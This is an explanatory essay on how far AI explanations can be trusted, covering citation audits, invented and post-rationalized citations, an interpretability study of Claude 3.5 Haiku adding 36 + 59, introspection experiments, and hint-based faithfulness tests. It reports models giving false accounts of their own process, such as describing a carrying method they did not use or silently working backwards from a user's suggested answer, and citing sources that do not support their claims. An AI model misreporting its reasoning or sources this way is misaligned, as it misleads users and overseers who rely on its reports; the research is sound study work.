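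Reports that stated an assumption still lost quality, and in three of four conditions they lost more than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. This is weak evidence that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents chose when to state one and probably did so when the question was especially vague. It also doesn't show what would happen if a model had to state how it interpreted the question every time.

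In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings of a request, each with its own answer. The replies covered more of the valid answers than those from the comparison methods. Because longer lists tend to cover more, the training also penalised extra readings of clear requests. Even when accuracy stays the same, a stated reading lets the user see when the model has answered the wrong question.

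Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a model had to turn a user's question into a database query after asking a set number of clarifying questions. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, but on average, 2.9 of the ten were unimportant and the user could not answer 1.8. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in programming tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. Models also differ in how much they ask. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked more than necessary in 38% of the trials where it asked questions, while Gemini models tended to ask too little. A question is worth asking if the user can answer it and the answer would change the reply.

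### What models infer from things left unsaid

People leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Most people conclude that Theo has a wife, but formal theories of meaning predict only that if he hates sonnets, he has one. The four small models trained on such sentences for the study mostly agreed with people, but seemed to do so by matching surface patterns. Such sentences are difficult for any procedure that extracts assumptions, because people's judgments and formal theories can differ on which assumptions a sentence contains.

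Research agents fill larger gaps in a question. Wen and colleagues used a question about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When "moderate-to-severe" was removed from before the name of a skin disease in another question, the agent still discussed moderate and severe cases and kept its perfect score.

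Wen and colleagues also traced the words in the agents' searches. For vague questions, more of those words came from neither the question nor the documents found so far, which suggests that the agents drew on what they had learned in training. This works when the user's situation is the usual one, but the user with the tonsil patient gets a competent report on a different problem.

A model also can't offer an interpretation it has no information about. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for different films. A model with information about only one of the films has no basis for asking which one the user means.

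### Whose definition?

The same limit applies when a user asks a model to define its terms. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, a distributor must report unauthorised use of "the Trademarks", which the contract defines as the names on a certain list. When asked whether the distributor must also report use of a similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly if it saw only the reporting clause, and correctly if it also saw the definition.

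Current models follow a definition well when they are given one. On 1,244 items that gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed that meaning 99.8% of the time. Without the definition, the model used the word's ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

A definition written by the model is much less useful than one from the source. On questions about invented company vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 70% of the time with no definition and 97% with the source's definition. When it wrote a definition from general knowledge, it reached only 71%, because the definition corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong. Its stated confidence didn't help identify errors when familiar words had new meanings. For questions about a contract, it therefore helps to include the definitions clause.

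In real contracts, though, the source's definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the expected answers may be wrong, because a model drafted them and two models that reviewed 20 of the contract questions agreed with only 13 of the answers.

Asking a model to check a definition is not a safe substitute either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 faulty definitions that every tested model accepted. Most of these definitions were missing part of the original. One definition of "conversational" omitted "between the user and the system", so it also covered two machines exchanging messages.

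### A word that changes meaning between steps

Even a good definition can lose its hold as an argument goes on. Consider this invented argument about a sleep app:

1. In a trial with 40,000 people, those who used the app slept two minutes longer a night than those who did not, and the difference was significant.
2. The app therefore improves sleep significantly.
3. Anything that improves sleep significantly makes people feel noticeably better the next day.
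4. The app therefore makes people feel noticeably better the next day.

Suppose each group had 20,000 people and the standard deviation of their sleep was one hour. If the app did nothing, a difference of two minutes or more would appear in fewer than one in 1,000 such trials, so step 1 is true in the statistical sense. Step 2 repeats step 1. Step 3 is plausible if "significantly" means "by a large amount", and step 4 appears to follow from steps 2 and 3. A checker that takes the steps one at a time could pass all four.

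The argument still fails because no single meaning makes both step 2 and step 3 acceptable. If the word means "unlikely to be chance", step 3 is false, since a big enough trial can detect a gain too small for anyone to feel. If it means "large", step 2 is false. The hidden premise is that two minutes is a large gain.

Logicians call this fault equivocation. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and presented it with as many as three misleading arguments for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 405B kept its correct answer despite equivocation 19% of the time, GPT-4 65% and DeepSeek-V3 92%. These are old models, and the arguments also used invented facts, which may have caused some of the changes to wrong answers.

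Suppose the user had asked for definitions first, and the model had written "significant means unlikely to be due to chance" above step 1. The four steps would read the same as before. A checker that judged step 3 by itself would probably still take "significant" to mean "large". The method of Ling and colleagues would show the checker the definition only if step 3 cited it. GPT-6 Astra's high score does not show whether a model would keep to the definition here, because those items did not test the use of a definition across a long argument.

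The definition exposes the fault once someone puts it in place of the word. Step 3 then reads "anything that improves sleep by an amount unlikely to be due to chance makes people feel noticeably better the next day", which few readers would accept. A user can request this directly:

> Define "significant". Then rewrite every step with the definition in place of the word, and say whether each step is still true and still follows.

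She can also do the replacement herself, which takes a minute for one word and four steps. This works here because a short phrase can express each meaning of "significant". For a word such as "fair", there may be no phrase that can replace it at every step.

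## Sources: whether a citation exists, supports the claim and was used

In the rent example, only a source could settle the claim that landlords commonly apply a 30% limit. Suppose the model adds a link to a survey of landlords. The link may lead nowhere, or the survey may exist but report a limit of 35%. Even if the survey reports 30%, the model may have taken that figure from its training and found the survey afterwards. The reply may also contain another claim that needs a source just as much but has none, such as one about how often tenants fall behind.

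Even so, a citation is the easiest part of an explanation to check, because it points to a document outside the reply. Anyone can open the document and find out whether a claim about its contents is false. Hidden premises are harder to check because a reader must notice them before she can question them. And if a model says it "first considered income", she can't look up whether it did.

### An audit of Google's health answers

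Google often shows an "AI Overview" above its ordinary search results, a short answer written by its Gemini model, usually with links to web pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested whether the linked pages support the answers in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with a physician-written marking scheme for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

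The researchers saved each overview with its links and collected the text of the linked pages. The usable overviews contained 24,060 statements, about seven each. The researchers then used HallOumi, an open model that compares statements with documents, to check whether a cited page supported each cited statement.

| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and HallOumi found support | 5,735 | 23.8% |
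| Cited, and HallOumi found no support | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but no support found and at least one page unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

HallOumi therefore accepted 47.1% of the cited statements it could judge. To test HallOumi itself, people judged 100 statements by hand. They accepted 67, and HallOumi accepted 54. The published figures imply that it accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people accepted (76%) and 3 of the 33 that they rejected (9%). If s is the true share of supported statements, then:

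> 0.471 = 0.76 × s + 0.09 × (1 − s)

This gives an s of about 0.57, which matches the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report after their own correction. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 69%. If we include uncited factual statements and exclude those with unreadable pages, only about 40% of factual statements had a supporting citation.

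In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. The instruction could still be good advice, but the parent could not check it from the citations.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' marking schemes. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness, and those without citations scored about as well as the rest (40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2%). This is less surprising given that, even on accuracy alone, 89% of the lost points were for content the overviews left out, which citations could not have supported.

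### Invented sources

A program can test whether a web address works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses cited by ten models and research agents. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was none, they counted the address as invented.

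By this test, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses counted as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate, at 13.3%. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% counted as invented, because most of the dead links had once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, so the true rates could be lower. The ten systems tested are older than current ones.

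Invented addresses are largely preventable. When GPT-5.1 could run the same test on its own links, the share that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The smaller GPT-5 nano also had the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. In another kind of text, Theoria's judges caught false citations planted in proofs.

Some invented citations still end up in court. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. A defence lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 earlier cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and a brief he filed after that cited another invented case. He said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered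 a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

If he had looked up ten of the 60 cases at random, he would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database that lists 1,600 court documents with AI errors, from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

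Looking up a case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the argument. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another New York case from 2026, the court sanctioned a lawyer for invented citations. It did not count real cases on the right topic whose rulings were completely misdescribed among the invented citations, though it called such citations "grossly misleading", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

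### Real sources that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports, then checked each citation. A program tried to open the link, and a model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
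|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column probably overstates the failures. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. But the gap between the last two columns is large, and a reader who checks only that the linked page is about the right subject will miss these failures.

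More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many pages.

A source can also support a claim only in part. Suppose a report claims that a drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30%, and the cited trial found this only in people over 70. The source is relevant and the number is right, but the claim is too broad. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in answers by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 to biomedical research questions. It classed 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting it partly and 15.9% as the wrong paper. With Claude Opus as the judge, the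 share classed as the wrong paper was 10.6%.

People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training sorted 148 claims into four categories, such as "supported" and "partial", and agreed on 88.5% of them. A difference of a few percentage points between two audits therefore means little, but this much disagreement could not explain why so many statements in Google's overviews lacked support.

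Audits also differ in what they count. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of medical answers. In that audit, about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and across seven models, between 50% and 90% of whole responses were not fully supported. The second range is higher partly because a single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail.

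News answers have similar problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC and other public broadcasters in 18 countries, the broadcasters' journalists assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's press release (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. These figures describe the assistants as they were in 2025, and they have changed since then.

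### Sources attached afterwards

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may sometimes write an answer first and then find pages that agree with it, although their data can't show whether it does. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization". Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that names Berlin. The model replies "Berlin" and cites the document. The reply would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or knew it from training and cited the document because it agreed.

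Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must be correct and the document must also have had a causal effect on the statement. They tested this with Command R+, a model that the company Cohere designed to answer from retrieved documents:

1. The model answered a question from five documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
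3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers recorded whether it now cited that document for the phrase.

A bare phrase at the end of a document is not evidence, so a model that cites it may just be matching words. In the cases where Command R+ repeated the original statement, it cited the document containing the phrase 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

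These percentages measure how often the bait worked, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document might also have supported the statement before the researchers altered it. To rule this out, they would need to know how often the model cites the same document on a second run without the added phrase.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing test of this kind and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. It also tested three search agents whose training rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from, and one was slightly worse.

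Models also cite sources that contradict or omit their answers. *Cited but Unused* (2026) identified claims that models had made from memory and that none of the supplied passages could support. Four small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages. A reader who opened the cited passage would at least find the claim missing.

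van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it short questions, such as one about the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to add a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document had a strong effect. The values at the point where the model wrote the answer were not among the most important, so the citation may come from a process that runs partly separately from the one that produces the answer. This is evidence about one small model and very simple questions.

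Replies also sometimes omit sources that the model used. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and traced some claims to pages that the search had returned but the reply did not cite. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses "omission" for a source that influenced the answer but that the model does not list, and "false attribution" for a listed source that had no influence.

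As with the triangle's perimeter, the tenant can use a survey that supports the claim, whether the model found the survey before or after it had the figure. But a page that a model chose because it agrees with an answer is weak evidence of what other pages report, so she may want to search for surveys with different results.

Whether a model used the source it cites matters more to someone who relies on the system repeatedly. A hospital might give a model its treatment guideline and get correct answers with correct citations. If the model is answering from memory, its answers may stay the same when the hospital changes the guideline. The hospital could check this by changing a dose in a test copy and asking again.

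### Claims that needed a source and had none

About a fifth of the statements in Google's overviews were factual but had no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although the pattern was weaker for short questions.

Not every factual statement needs a source. Wikipedia's editors have long added the label "citation needed" to sentences they think do. *Citation Needed* (2019) asked editors of several language editions why a sentence should have a citation, and sorted the reasons into categories. It then had crowd workers label a large set of sentences with these categories, and trained models to predict whether a sentence needs a citation and why.

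There are also reasons not to require a citation. A prompt in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) lists common knowledge and descriptions of a work's plot, for which the work itself can serve as the source. But what counts as common knowledge depends on the reader. A parent may need a source for the warning signs of a head injury even if a nurse does not.

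It is unclear how well models decide which sentences need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared how often people and models choose sentences as needing one. For sentences with a person's name, the rate was 51.7% for people, 51.2% for Claude, 48.5% for GPT-5 and 42.5% for Gemini. Similar rates don't mean they chose the same sentences. Llama 1B, whose choices the paper describes as close to random, had a rate of 49.7%, nearer to the human rate than GPT-5's.

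Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested whether models avoid making unsupported claims, which is easier than finding such claims in a finished answer. Two models had a tool that could supply missing evidence, and their instructions forbade guessing. Qwen3-32B still made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 answers, while Gemma 4 used the tool every time and made none. In a separate experiment, an automatic rule forced a check on 21 unsupported claims, and 11 turned out to be true. A true claim can therefore still need a source, and a model that flagged only the claims it doubted would miss some that need evidence.

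### What it costs to check

The average overview in the Google audit was 283 words long, which takes a minute or two to read. Overviews with citations linked to 8.5 pages on average, and checking them all at two minutes a page would take another 17 minutes. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode gave 113 web addresses per question, which would take nearly four hours to check at the same rate.

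Finding that a claim lacks support also takes longer than confirming that it has some. The parent could stop reading as soon as one page advised keeping the child awake, but she would have to read every cited page to the end to learn that none did. Some systems make this worse by listing links that the answer never cites, which *DeepTRACE* (2025) describes as creating a false impression of validation.

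Asking for an exact quotation from each source makes the citations easier to check, because the reader can search the page for the quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), most of the larger models could provide exact quotations for clinical claims, but Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash left more than 40% of their claims without one. The reader still has to read the surrounding sentences, since a condition such as "in people over 70" may be in the next line.

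She can also limit her checking to the claims that would change what she does. For the parent, those are the instruction to keep the child awake and perhaps the list of symptoms that call for a doctor. If a cited page supports the instruction, she still has to decide whether to trust the page. Google's overviews cited commercial health sites more often, and hospitals and government health services less often, than the ordinary results did. A link to a national health service would give her a better reason to follow the advice than a link to an anonymous blog, even if both pages contained the same sentence.

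## A sum that the model explains by a method it did not use

A user cannot look up whether a model "first considered income", but researchers who can read and change a model's internal values can test such a process report. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a simple sum. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

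Researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but as far as the researchers could tell, the model had not used it.

### Two paths to 95

The researchers describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6". For this sum, one path through the model estimated the size of the result. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated another for a sum near 92. In a separate path that worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

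This method gives the right sum whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Here the estimate was off by 3.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it when the text contains no sum. In a list of references, for example, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

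### How the researchers traced and tested the paths

A model's own units are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model. It imitates that part with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. They labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.
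3. For the sum 36 + 59, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram of the main paths.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed one group of features at a time, and checked whether the later groups and the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

The last step is necessary because the diagram describes the substitute, and the original model may work differently. In another of the researchers' examples, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento", so the step through Texas was real. A model that explained "Austin" by saying that Dallas is in Texas would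 be right about part of its process, though the diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

For the sum, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. This weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92.

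The intact size estimate is better evidence against carrying than the answer 98, which carrying could also produce, since 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits, so disturbing that sum should also affect the tens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the size estimate hardly depended on the last-digit path.

### What the diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even there, the diagram captures only a small part of what the model does. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words. The labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought a "6 + 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because they had looked only at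 ordinary texts.

The model may therefore have used a carrying step that the substitute missed. But its account would still be poor, because it leaves out the size estimate, and the interventions confirmed that the estimate contributed to the sum.

The diagram also covers only the answer. The researchers repeated the analysis on the conversation that included the question "how did you get that?" and found the same features behind "95", but they did not trace what produced the words about carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, and nothing required the explanation to match the method. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

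Explanations do not always fail in this way. In another problem, the model wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the evidence suggested that it really had calculated this. In a third, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, without saying so.

### The whiteboard

The model followed both paths to 95 in parallel through its layers, during the single run that produced the answer. It writes an explanation one word at a time, but words can still describe parallel work ("meanwhile, I estimated the size"), so writing in sequence does not by itself make the explanation wrong. However, the model's one-word answer contained no record of either path.

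In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest imagining yourself in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. To solve a long problem, you would write down intermediate results. You might do several calculations in your head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. The board would contain what you needed to continue, but a visitor who took it for a record of your reasoning could easily be wrong.

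They write the process as:

> Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k runs, M is the model, and ⊕ means that the new token goes at the end. They call the text the state of the computation because it is the only thing a run adds for later runs to use.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One rule multiplies the earlier numbers in pairs from opposite ends and adds the products:

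> 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

A program that follows this rule needs every earlier number, but a reader can't tell from the list which rule it followed. Another standard formula gets 42 by multiplying 14 by 3, and it produces the same list. A program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well, but someone who read the numbers literally would misread every one.

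When the model answered "95" to 36 + 59, the conversation contained only the question. When it was asked to explain, the conversation contained the sum, the answer and the request. Someone who read that text with no memory of the calculation, but who knew how people add, would probably write about carrying the 1.

The analogy shows that written steps can differ from the computation, but not how often they do. Levy and colleagues say outright that such steps are not a faithful explanation, which goes further than the studies they cite. Those studies found that the steps can omit or misstate things. Levy and colleagues also leave open the possibility that training on ordinary language makes models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. Some written steps do seem to work as they appear to. Pan and colleagues, for example, describe a component that looks back at "Step 4" when the model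 is about to write "Step 5".

The whiteboard comparison also overstates how much the model forgets. Each run recreates the internal values for all the earlier tokens exactly as they were, and later runs can use them. In practice, the software stores these values to save time. Sarkar's claim that a model has no information about the calculation behind its answer is therefore too strong. The model can access that information but may not use it when explaining itself.

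### What models can report about their internal states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal values and then asked the models about them, to test whether they can use such information. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", he recorded a model's values while it processed text in capitals and subtracted its values for a comparison text. He told the model that "thoughts" might be injected into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added the pattern to its internal values, and in others he added nothing.

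Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it noticed an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. It said so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Even with the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, and other models did worse. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the rate of false detections for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at about zero.

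Another experiment comes closer to asking a model "how did you get that?" Lindsey made it look as though the model had answered "bread" where the word made no sense. Asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. When he repeated the test but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal values at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its answer therefore depended on internal values from before that answer, not only on the visible text.

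Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if it meets four requirements. The report must be accurate, which "I carried the 1" is not. It must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may say so only because it was trained to. The dependence must run inside the model, rather than through text it has already written. Finally, the model must in some way register the state as its own before putting it into words, which the experiments support only indirectly.

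Training can greatly raise the detection rate. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms. The paper takes this as a sign that models have abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, but the training could also have created the ability.

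Either way, the models in these experiments report which concept is present. They were not asked to describe a method, such as combining an estimate with a last digit. Lindsey also warns that the rest of a reply may be made up. For example, the experiment could not confirm Opus 4.1's description of the injected thought as "overly intense".

### Words that a model is ready to say

A later Anthropic study looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change at one layer affects what the model goes on to write. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

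> J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the internal values at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the values in the last layer at the same token or any later one. Applying J_ℓ to the current values gives a ranked list of words that those values tend to make the model output, now or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from the effects of one particular text.

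When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. The researchers found that only a few such words are strongly active at a time. When they suppressed this part of the activity, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Most of the model's features lie outside this reportable part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the rest to the brain circuits that adjust your posture while you read. The method is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

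This suggests why the model did not report how it actually added 36 and 59. A single word is unlikely to express "adding something near 36 to something near 60", so the model may be unable to report that path. Testing this would require applying the new method to the old sum.

### Naming a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) criticises another Anthropic tool, which describes a model's internal states in full sentences. One copy of the model turns a state into an English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the state closely.

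They object that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. For example, a description might link a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only those words, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

The tool's developers had run a similar test, removing individual claims about the input text. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false claims close to the subject, then unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the subject more than truth. The share of invented details also stayed level during training.

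The developers advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no other test for a hidden goal in a commercial model, because nobody knows the true answer. They rate interventions such as the Texas swap more highly because these can prove an explanation wrong, although the features the researchers swapped still came from the substitute.

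They do not discuss the word lists of Gurnee and colleagues, which have a firmer basis because the method builds them from measured effects on the model's output. Still, a list that contained "92" during the sum would show that the model had an estimate, but not that it then combined the estimate with a last digit.

### Shoppers and stockings

People also give convincing explanations that miss the cause. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to choose those on the right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the fabric. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what drives their judgments, so they rely on common beliefs about how people make such choices. The model's answer about carrying looks similar, because it describes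 a familiar method instead of the one the model used.

As Šekrst and Geld note, Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual people's reports with effects measured across groups. Some shoppers would have picked a pair on the right anyway, so the pattern cannot show why any one of them chose as they did. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, intervened in the same calculation that the model had described.

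Later experiments on people came closer to this. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces in some trials. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In this experiment, the researchers had a record of which face each person had chosen.

The comparison with people also fails because the model gives a different kind of report. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what a person attended to during a task from explanations that need further inference. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says "I carried the 1" is reporting a step she paid attention to, and she is usually right. The model produced the same words without performing the step. A reader who believes the model because people are reliable about such steps is assuming a connection between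 doing a step and reporting it that this model lacked.

Finally, the model's reason does justify its answer of 95, whereas the shoppers' reason could not have justified their choice, because the fabric was the same in every pair.

### A false report and a valid argument

Written out in full, the carrying method is a short proof:

> 36 + 59 = (30 + 6) + (50 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

Carrying the 1 moves the 10 in 15 to the tens column. As in the imagined case of the triangle's perimeter, the model's explanation is a false report of how it got the answer but a valid argument for that answer.

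An accurate report of the model's method might even have been less useful to someone checking the sum. The reasoning "It is about 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95" works only if the estimate is off by less than 5, and the report would include no reason to believe that it is.

The false report misleads anyone who uses it to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, so a tester who believed the model's account would look for similar errors in sums that need a carry. But a model that combines an estimate with a last digit could also go wrong on 32 + 47, which needs no carry.

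## Hints that change an answer, and explanations that predict the next one

Tracing the sum 36 + 59 required access to a model's internal values. Researchers who can see only a model's text can test its explanations by changing the question and comparing the answers. Some add a hint that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Others test whether someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answer to a similar question. Models' explanations often omit the hint, but they do help people predict answers.

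### Planting a hint

A hint test goes like this:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers A.
2. They ask again with an added line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong.
3. If the model now answers C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.
4. They report how often it does, as a share of the changed answers.

The researchers don't need to look inside the model, because they supplied the cause of the change. If the model still answers A, the hint had no visible effect, so they can't conclude anything from its failure to mention the professor. One weakness is that models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a few of the switches to C would have happened without the hint.

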